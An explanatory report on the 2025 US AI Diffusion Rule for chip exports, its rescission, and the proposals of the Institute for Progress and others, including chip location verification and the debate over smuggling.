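# Alec Stapp and the Institute for Progress on the AI Diffusion Rule and its 2025 rescission

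## What the AI Diffusion Framework required and how it was withdrawn

Alec Stapp is the co-founder and co-CEO of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. He was previously director of technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute. His IFP biography, *Alec Stapp*, lists papers mainly on biosecurity, infrastructure and immigration. IFP also works on the funding and organisation of science and on emerging technology, which includes AI chips. Foundations such as Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation fund IFP, which accepts no donations from companies or foreign governments, according to its *Team* page.

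The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It limited how many of these chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, put export controls on the weights of some AI models, the numerical values a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

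### Why chips, and what the earlier controls missed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) starts from how developers make an AI model. They first write its architecture in code, which produces meaningless output until they train the model. In training, they run vast amounts of data through it while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the output becomes useful. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, and the leading developers had been multiplying the computing power they used every year. Architectures are often public, but a government or company without the chips still cannot produce the weights. Chips are also physical goods that somebody has to ship, so officials can require licences to export them. BIS wanted to control chip exports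 because it expected advanced models to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

BIS had already begun requiring licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and extended the requirement to more countries of concern. It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

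Those controls dealt with chips reaching particular places and owners, even in small numbers, but did much less about large numbers going everywhere else. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence requirement applied. A customer could also avoid the controls by renting computing power from a data centre in a third country, training a model there and taking away the finished weights. The new rule addressed both routes but did not restrict the ordinary use of AI models over the internet.

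### Three groups of countries

BIS required licences worldwide, with exceptions that varied by destination. Commentators usually call the resulting groups of destinations Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve of the allies were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to buyers barred from having them. It also expected companies in these places to use AI in ways that served common security interests. Those companies could keep buying chips without a licence if they signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent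 such companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule. A company's ownership had to qualify as well as its location, so a data centre in Germany with a parent company in the Gulf was not eligible.

Tier 3 comprised Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For these, BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would deny any licence application.

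Every other country was in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, and members of the European Union and NATO such as Poland and Portugal. Nearly all the new provisions in the rule concerned this group.

### What a Tier 2 country could get

BIS set its limits in a unit called total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The technical note to the chip control, which GOMSA (2026) reproduces, has a worked case: 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits comes to 300 × 16 = 4,800, the level at which a chip fell under the rule. (Some slower chips also fell under it if they packed enough performance into a small area.)

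Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips at the time, manages about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The rule's two best-known limits then convert as follows:

- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s
- Low-volume exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The same division gives the other limits for Tier 2.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Applies to | Counts towards the country cap? |
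|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP in total, 2025–2027 | about 50,000 | each country | Yes |
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | about 1,700 | each owner of chips | No |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 | each company in each country | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one country | depends on the company | each company | No |

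The 50,000 chips were a total for the three years, though some accounts of the rule treat them as a yearly quota. BIS defined the figure as the installed base it would permit through 2027, and expressly ruled out treating it as new capacity on top of the previous year's. The confusion comes from a sentence in the explanatory part of the document, which describes BIS adding up the chips licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". The binding text has BIS adding them up cumulatively from 2025. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and a country got room back when chips broke down or left the country.

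BIS would presume approval for applications up to the cap and refuse those beyond it. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent, to around 100,000 H100s, but the list of such countries was empty when the rule was published.

The low-volume exception required no licence and was for universities, smaller companies and other buyers with no plans to train a leading model. The buyer certified that it was within its annual limit, and the exporter sent the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of more than about 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm that was honest about its ownership could not increase its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. IFP later criticised this exception. BIS confirmed in its press release,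 *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that orders under the exception did not count against a country's allocation.

Companies that wanted to build large data centres could also become validated end users. BIS would vet a company once, after which the company could receive chips without applying for a licence each time. According to the agency's questions and answers, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the conditions included compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services, and checks on staff, owners and suppliers.

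National validated status was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3. It came with the allowance in the table, which grew every quarter until 2027. Several companies could each hold an allowance in the same country. BIS set the allowances so that the resulting clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

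Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the other Tier 1 countries, and in practice it suited the big American cloud providers. One authorisation let the holder build anywhere outside Tier 3, within limits on where it placed its chips:

- at least 75% of its AI computing power had to stay in Tier 1 countries, the United States included
- no more than 7% could go to any single country outside Tier 1
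- a company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least 50% at home.

An American company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 across all of Tier 2, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there, and none of these would have counted towards the country cap of 50,000. That cap drew the most attention, but it limited only what a country's unvalidated buyers could get under ordinary licences. How much computing power ended up in India or the Emirates would have depended far more on whether validated companies chose to build there, and how quickly BIS approved them, than on the cap.

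### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, because limiting chips achieves little if someone can steal a finished model's weights and send the files anywhere. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model, meaning one whose developer has not published the weights, if its training took 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and left open the possibility of a better measure later. It chose 10^26 because weights below that level were already in data centres around the world, and because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities markedly easier.

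Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The 1,700 chips allowed under the low-volume exception would need nearly five years. A country could thus have crossed the threshold by putting its entire ordinary allocation into one cluster, although BIS expected the leading developers to be building clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

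Companies from Tier 1 countries could store controlled weights anywhere outside Tier 3 without a licence if the facility met certain security requirements. BIS would review licence applications from other companies under a presumption of denial. The control also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US jurisdiction.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of publication, including to researchers and small companies, outweighed the risks for now. A closed model was also exempt if it was less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. This second exemption would narrow the control as open models improved, without BIS having to amend the rule.

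### The announcement of May 2025

Two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The agency argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. It gave no figures to support these claims. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and ordered enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS promised to issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. As Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out, BIS gave no timetable and did not say what the replacement would contain.

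BIS did not dispute in its announcement that chips were reaching China through third countries, and two of the three guidance documents it issued the same day dealt with that problem.

The document on Chinese chips concerned Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS believed their makers had probably used American technology without the necessary licence, so anyone dealing in the chips also risked breaking US law. In the first version of its press release, BIS went further and called the use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world a violation, as quoted in Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. BIS soon changed this to a warning about the "risks" of using them; Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted an updated release by 16 May.

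A policy statement covered the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI diffusion rule* (2025) explained that the statement relied on catch-all controls. These require a licence for a transaction that would otherwise not need one if the supplier knows of a prohibited use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. The remaining document advised companies on how to guard their supply chains against diversion.

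The guidance was much weaker than the rule it replaced. It explained how BIS interpreted companies' existing duties. It set no limit on how many chips a Malaysian or Emirati data centre could buy, and it created little new risk for a cloud provider with no knowledge of a prohibited use.

### Eighteen months without a formal rescission

A press release cannot repeal a regulation. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still legally in effect. BIS was "announcing" a rescission in one version of the press release and "initiating" one in another, and the Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO concluded that the order not to enforce the regulation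 was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

By then BIS had made one attempt, sending a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrawing it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The government's regulatory agenda had described that project as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and putting a simpler framework in its place.

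The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph of the regulations that contained the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Because of the delay, exporters could reasonably wonder whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. In mid-2026 BIS had to tell them that it still enforced the requirement, according to ST&R's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

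The Commerce Department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), an investors' newsletter, gives the Federal Register citation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new BIS rule, in force since 19 November, that restores the country-based licence requirements from before the Diffusion Rule. The new rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all Tier 2 countries under the Biden rule, but exempts buyers with an American parent. It also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The 2025 guidance had responded to such rentals mostly with warnings.

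## What Stapp and the Institute for Progress said about the rule and its replacement

Alec Stapp has made no known public statement on the AI Diffusion Rule or its rescission. His one known comment on chip exports is from December 2025 and concerns China. According to the foreign-policy think tank CFR, President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there. Stapp called this a "massive own goal". He pointed out that the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best chip approved for export to China, and argued that computing power was the main thing keeping the United States ahead. The newsletter writer thezvi quoted Stapp's post in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*.

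That comment does not indicate what Stapp thought of the Diffusion Rule, whose new limits fell mainly on Tier 2 countries. Someone could oppose H200 sales to China and either support or oppose a cap on Poland. The day before the announcement, IFP had published a detailed paper on the same chips, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), but Stapp is not among its four authors.

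### IFP's submission of March 2025

IFP commented on the rule on 15 March 2025, two months before companies had to comply. It did so in response to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan, the new administration's strategy for AI. The submission, IFP (2025), covered six subjects, including power plants for data centres, visas for researchers and, last, export controls. It names no individual author, so it cannot be taken as Stapp's own view.

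IFP started from the claim that access to chips is the United States' largest advantage over China in AI. As evidence, it quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said the company's problem had "never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". One remark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though few people were better placed to know.

Even so, IFP thought that using broad bans to protect the advantage would hurt American firms. In the short term, bans make these firms less competitive in the restricted markets. Over time, they push buyers towards other suppliers, who may grow into serious competitors, and give foreign manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their products. A ban also does nothing to stop a chip from working normally once smugglers have moved it to China.

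IFP described the costs more cautiously on its website than in the filed text. On the website, it wrote that the bans "could come at a cost", while the filed text states the cost as a fact. The website version also omits the sentence about foreign competitors. Neither version includes a figure for lost sales.

IFP still favored strict controls on China, and in the same submission it asked BIS to restrict the H20 as well. It objected to relying on bans alone and wanted a tool that would work on chips sold to everyone else.

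### Sixty shell companies

The one part of the Diffusion Rule that IFP criticised directly was the low-volume exception (officially Low Processing Performance, or LPP), with its licence-free 1,700 H100s a year. IFP expected smugglers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore to register dozens of shell companies online and order the full amount for each:

60 companies × 1,700 chips = 102,000 H100s

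IFP rounded this to 100,000 chips, which it said was as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. Smugglers could obtain that many within a year, and it was about twice a Tier 2 country's three-year cap.

The scheme would have been harder to carry out than the multiplication makes it seem. Companies with the same parent shared one allowance, so the 60 companies would have had to hide their common owner and sign 60 false certificates. At roughly $25,000 for an H100, each order would have been worth more than $40 million, and a supplier might well have questioned an order that large from a company registered the month before.

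Chinese buyers have got past that kind of scrutiny before, though. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites Huawei, which obtained chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as an example of how Chinese firms use shell companies and intermediary design firms. Those were factory orders for chips made to a customer's design and did not involve the low-volume exception, but they make it hard to dismiss IFP's worry by assuming that someone would have noticed.

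IFP was therefore complaining that one part of the rule was too loose, while BIS later withdrew the rule because it considered the whole of it too burdensome. In the submission, IFP took no position on the country caps and did not ask BIS to keep or repeal the rule. It mentioned the limits on large purchases only to explain why smugglers would turn to small purchases.

The rescission left the gap open. After BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, a company in Malaysia or Singapore with no parent in an embargoed country no longer needed an exception to buy 1,700 chips, or even 17,000.

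### Conditional export controls

As a replacement, IFP proposed what it called conditional export controls. When BIS finds a new problem, such as large-scale smuggling through some country, it normally restricts more chips or more destinations. Under IFP's proposal, BIS would still add the restriction but exempt chips with built-in features that make them harder to smuggle or misuse. Nvidia and its competitors would then have a commercial reason to develop such features, because they could sell those chips to more customers with less paperwork. Elsewhere in the submission, IFP similarly proposed giving data-centre builders faster permits in return for stronger security.

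BIS could have done this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which already allows it to attach conditions to licences. Many controls already depend on a product's technical characteristics, but IFP wanted BIS to set conditions that no product yet met, so that companies would design products to meet them.

IFP cited the "encryption carve-out" that BIS made in 2016 as a precedent. The carve-out exempted sensitive data from the usual export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. Consultants began advising companies to meet the standard because it simplified compliance, and the government later added the same exemption to its rules on military technology. All the major American cloud providers now offer and advertise storage that meets the standard.

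The comparison is good evidence that a condition in an export rule can change what an industry sells, but it is weaker as a forecast for chips. Encryption was a mature technology in 2016, and customers wanted it anyway because it protected their own data. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur gets no such benefit from a chip that reports its location to someone in America. The buyer gets permission to own the chip, which may be enough, but only while no other supplier offers a comparable chip without the condition.

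For a first step, IFP suggested changing the low-volume exception in two ways:

- BIS would list the countries it suspected of being smuggling hotspots and sharply lower the number of chips a company there could receive each year unconditionally.
- A company in a listed country could still receive the full 1,700 if the additional chips had a feature such as geolocation. BIS might also require checks on the customer's identity.

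IFP did not suggest a figure for the lower limit. If BIS had chosen 100 chips, the 60 shell companies could have obtained 6,000 H100s without location checks instead of 102,000, and a smuggler would have needed 1,020 companies to obtain the original number. The obvious way around the lower limit would have been to register the companies in an unlisted country, so BIS would have had to keep the list up to date.

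Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* sums up the rule's conditions for large purchases as security standards and strict reporting. Those conditions applied to the company and its data centre. IFP wanted conditions that applied to the chip itself, so that they would still apply if someone moved it elsewhere.

### How a chip can prove where it is

IFP did not specify how geolocation should work. Satellite positioning would work poorly because data centres block the signals and smugglers can fake them. The usual proposal instead measures signal delay, which limits how far away a chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

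Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. A server at a known place, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip answered and that nobody prepared the answer beforehand. The server records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

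maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds and could not pass. (Over a radio link at the full speed of light, the limit for a 10-millisecond reply would be 1,500 km, which still rules out China.)

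The method can prove from a quick reply that a chip is nearby, but it cannot prove that a chip has been moved. Congestion, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing time all add delay, so a slow reply may come from a chip that never moved. An owner can also make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. A slow or missing reply therefore only gives BIS a reason to ask questions.

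Geography also limits the precision. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam only if replies arrived within a millisecond or so, and real networks often add more delay than that.

The location check would miss some evasion. It would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, or chips changing owner within the same building, because the chips would not move. A thief who managed to copy a chip's secret key could also install it in a machine in Singapore, which would respond to the check while the chip ran in China.

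A smuggler could also disconnect the chips, and they would keep working. IFP's complaint that bans do nothing once a chip is smuggled therefore applies to location verification too. But the disconnected chips would stop responding to location checks, which would give BIS an early warning and the name of the buyer who lost them. This would deter a data-centre company that hopes to order again next year. It would do less to deter the owner of 60 disposable shell companies, who could place all the orders before the first check failed, unless BIS made suppliers deliver in stages.

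IFP still supported tracking after the submission, and in the spring of 2025 its report *The H20 Problem* recommended that BIS track chips after export. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20. IFP then dropped the report's first recommendation as unnecessary but stood by the one on tracking.

### Back doors, kill switches and licences that expire

Critics of such features worry first about security. An attacker could exploit a function that lets an outsider query a chip, and a flaw in a widely used chip would affect hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. IFP's answer was to require that the mechanisms be designed to resist tampering, protect privacy and introduce no insecure "back doors" or "kill switches". It also wanted the government to fund some of the necessary research, including a prize competition for tamper-resistant enclosures for chips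 and servers.

IFP acknowledged that much work remained. It described leading chips as "very vulnerable to invasive physical attacks" and wrote that Nvidia's existing security features, which could support tracking, worked for a rack of servers but were not yet robust enough for a whole cluster. A state laboratory could probably defeat an early version of location verification on a few chips, but smuggling on the scale IFP described would mean defeating it on tens of thousands, one at a time, which would cost considerably more.

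The other worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that building back doors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, like the feature that finds a lost phone. By December, Reuters had reported that Nvidia had built such software, which estimated a chip's location partly from communication delays.

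Nvidia and IFP were closer on the technology than the argument about back doors made it seem, but they differed on who should decide whether to use it. Software that owners can decline to install won't stop a smuggler unless declining has a consequence. Under IFP's proposal, owners who declined would face a lower limit on purchases. IFP's best reply on trust is the encryption precedent, in which a government standard became a selling point, although foreign buyers may see a location check differently.

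IFP hoped that BIS could eventually also reward more ambitious features. One was metering, which would record how a chip was used without revealing the owner's data. Another was to sell chips in fixed sets and slow their communication with chips outside the set, so that a buyer could not link thousands of them to train a large model. A third was offline licensing, which IFP described as a way to enforce restrictions on who uses a chip or where. Offline licensing is harder to reconcile with IFP's rejection of kill switches.

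Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which expires after a set time or amount of computation. The owner must then obtain a new licence, and can load it without connecting the chip to the internet. A smuggled chip would stop or slow down once its licence expired. Location verification cannot do this, and offline licensing is the closest the submission comes to a remedy for chips that have already been smuggled.

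It also means that whoever issues the licences can disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This differs from what engineers usually call a kill switch, because nobody can send a command that shuts the chip down immediately, a hacker has no remote channel to break into, and the buyer knows the expiry terms in advance. These differences answer most of the security objection but do little to build trust. A ministry in Riyadh or Brasília that feared losing its data centre in a dispute with Washington would fear it almost as much if the shutdown took 90 days.

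IFP's sentence could be read narrowly, with "insecure" describing the kill switches as well as the back doors, so that a secure way to disable chips would be acceptable. Offline licensing is consistent with that reading, but not with a broader one that rules out any power to disable a customer's chips from outside. IFP did not say which it meant or who would issue the licences, and a foreign buyer would want to know both. Location verification does not raise this problem, because a chip that fails the check keeps running.

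### Money for enforcement

Location checks would produce a stream of missed and slow replies that someone would have to investigate. IFP said BIS was short of money and staff and relied on outdated technology. It noted that one shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost twice the agency's budget for enforcing export controls. IFP asked Congress to grant the extra $32 million that BIS had requested for fiscal year 2025.

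IFP also suggested ways to raise money or find smugglers without a larger appropriation. BIS could charge fees for some export licence applications. It could also keep part of the fines it collects and use that money to reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in financial cases. Congress could let private individuals sue companies for breaking export rules and keep a share of the penalty, as qui tam suits already allow for fraud against the government.

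These proposals are less novel than the ones about chips, but they would have done more against the 60 shell companies in the short run. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have received a certificate for each of those orders, but it needed people to read the certificates and notice that dozens of new companies shared an address or a director.

### The Chip Security Act and the rule of November 2026

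Members of Congress took up location verification within weeks of IFP's submission. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, a few days before BIS announced the rescission, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The department would also study further security mechanisms.

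The bill uses the same technology as IFP's proposal but a different incentive. IFP would have let a manufacturer keep selling chips without the feature, with a lower cap in countries where smuggling was suspected. Under the bill, a covered chip without the feature could not be exported. A flat requirement is simpler to enforce and leaves smugglers no supply of untracked new chips. It also burdens customers in countries where nobody suspects smuggling, which is the kind of burden IFP had set out to avoid.

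In the rescission announcement, BIS promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with trusted countries. The rule it issued in November 2026 overlaps with IFP's proposal in one respect, which is that the five countries it singles out include Malaysia and Singapore, the two IFP had named. But the rule's exemption depends on who owns the buyer, whereas IFP would have exempted chips whose location could be verified.

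## The dispute over capping chips for allies and other third countries

Much of the lobbying over the Diffusion Rule in early 2025 concerned Tier 2, the roughly 150 countries that were neither close allies nor under a US arms embargo. AI companies, chipmakers and think tanks disagreed about whether capping chip exports to these countries would keep chips out of China or push good customers towards Chinese suppliers.

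### Keeping the rule

The fullest defence of the rule is Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the company sent to BIS on 29 April. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. If so, chip limits matter most in the first two or three years, and market share lost in the 2030s matters much less.

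Anthropic wanted licensing to cover the whole world because Chinese buyers set up shell companies wherever exporters need no licence. It also wanted American companies to build data centres at home. It argued that chips and grid equipment were too scarce for large-scale construction both in the United States and abroad, and that some governments were offering hundreds of billions of dollars to attract data centres. Without the rule, it said, the United States might rely on foreign data centres within three to five years.

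Most of Anthropic's proposed changes would have tightened the rule. It asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip low-volume exception to a figure chosen by a committee of four agencies. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the U.S. government before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies, but a country with strong controls of its own could move up a tier. Anthropic also asked BIS to keep the rule in force during any revision, arguing that Chinese companies would use a pause to stockpile chips. They had ordered $16 billion of H20s before the government restricted that chip.

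Some of Anthropic's smuggling examples were weak. In one, a woman hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump, but they were ordinary Intel desktop chips. In another, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million, or about $226 each, less than a hundredth of the price of an H100. Nvidia dismissed such stories as "tall tales". In a more relevant case, prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips.

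### Repealing it

Nvidia had attacked the rule on 13 January, the day the Biden administration announced it. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and do nothing for American security.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the case about competitors the same day. Its vice president Daniel Castro expected that many countries, if pressed to choose between the United States and China, would prefer whichever offered uninterrupted access. He pointed out that only the United States was then threatening to cut them off. Castro also considered the earlier chip controls misguided and wanted American firms to win as much of the world market as they could.

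Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that a big cloud company with universal validated status, limited to 7 percent per country, could use most of its 25 percent allowance for Tier 2 in three large markets, such as India and Brazil, and have little left for anywhere else. Brookings also expected the few approved companies to grow close to their regulators and influence them to keep newcomers out. It wanted the new administration to shelve the rule and start again.

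Brookings left out the low-volume exception and the 50,000-chip country cap, which weaken its point about smaller countries. A university in Kenya or a bank in Costa Rica could have bought chips under either provision without going through an American cloud company. India is a better example because its buyers would probably have reached the cap quickly.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took the same side on 13 May, the day BIS announced the rescission. He told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology around the world, and that controls meant for hostile countries should not apply to friends and partners. In June he played down the risk of smuggling, arguing that the chips ship in eight-foot, two-ton server racks, so an inspector can visit a data centre and count them.

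Anthropic and the critics differed partly over whether chips were scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, it loses little revenue in the short run from a cap on Malaysia, because it can sell those chips in Texas instead. Brookings assumed that the caps would shrink the market for American chips, while Anthropic cited AI companies that were urgently seeking more of them. The evidence in 2025 favoured Anthropic, but shortages eventually end, and a customer who has built around another supplier may not come back. Nvidia and Anthropic also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells these chips and Anthropic needs many of them.

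### Replacing it with something simpler

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on 8 May, defended the idea of three tiers but not the way the Biden administration had drawn them. It proposed several changes:

- The favoured group would expand to include the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland.
- Other countries could negotiate their way into that group.
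- India would get a higher cap.
- Trusted cloud companies would no longer face the 7 percent limit for each country, but would still have to build mostly in the United States.
- The low-volume exception would fall from 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, then double each year for three years as chips improved.

The last change would start with a limit of 300, then raise it to 600, 1,200 and finally 2,400. At 2,400, a shell company could buy more computing power without a licence than under the Biden rule. Most of the protection would come in the first two years.

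Carnegie rejected a ban on nearly all exports because it would shut American cloud companies out of foreign markets and anger allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose help the United States needs to keep chipmaking equipment out of China. Carnegie also opposed removing all controls outside the embargoed countries because that would let smuggling continue and give away bargaining power over the Gulf states.

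IFP's published view was closest to Carnegie's. Both wanted continued controls on part of Tier 2 and a smaller low-volume exception. Like Nvidia and ITIF, IFP also worried that broad bans help foreign competitors. Unlike Carnegie, it wanted to rely on location checks and proposed no changes to the tiers or country caps.

### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

Huawei was the only Chinese company likely to replace Nvidia on any scale soon, and its chips were clearly worse. By Anthropic's comparison, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 1.04 trillion operations per second per watt, half the 2.08 trillion of Nvidia's GB200. Anthropic also cited a CSIS finding that only 20 percent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were free of defects, and wrote that this yield had not improved since 2020. That probably understated the company's progress, since the Financial Times had reported in February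 2025 that the yield for Huawei's newest chips was nearly 40 percent.

In a December 2025 paper on Hopper chips, IFP estimated that the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C. IFP expected no Chinese chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei could make varied more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Part of the difference may come from chips that TSMC had made for Huawei's intermediaries, which Huawei could use in addition to those made in China. IFP estimated in December that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would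 gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026.

Even the highest of these output figures is small next to what the Diffusion Rule allowed. At 780 trillion operations per second each, against 989 for an H100, Huawei's planned output for 2026 comes to:

600,000 × 780 ÷ 989 ≈ 473,000 H100-equivalents

Ten Tier 2 countries could have bought slightly more than that from Nvidia under their ordinary caps alone. Huawei would also have had to take the chips away from Chinese customers, who were short of them.

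Huawei's offers abroad were even smaller. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government withdrew the statement a day later. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale.

The Emirates are also the closest test of Castro's prediction. The United States had required licences for advanced chips there since 2023, and the Emirati company G42 responded by removing Chinese equipment so that it could work with American suppliers. But G42 had been promised something in return. A country facing a permanent cap it could not raise might have behaved differently, which is a good argument for Carnegie's clearer path to favoured status.

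The fear that capped countries would switch to Huawei was mostly unfounded for 2025 to 2027, because Huawei had too few chips to sell. Brookings's argument is stronger for the next decade, which was the period it had in mind. Caps that lasted into the 2030s would have given Brazil, India and the Gulf states a reason to pay for alternatives, and given Huawei time to produce them.

### How much smuggling runs through third countries?

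CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024, since nobody has counted them directly. Fist also directs IFP's work on emerging technology. He and Grunewald modelled two routes out of third countries. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy in bulk from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. For inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, they drew thousands of random values from ranges based on press reports. The results ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

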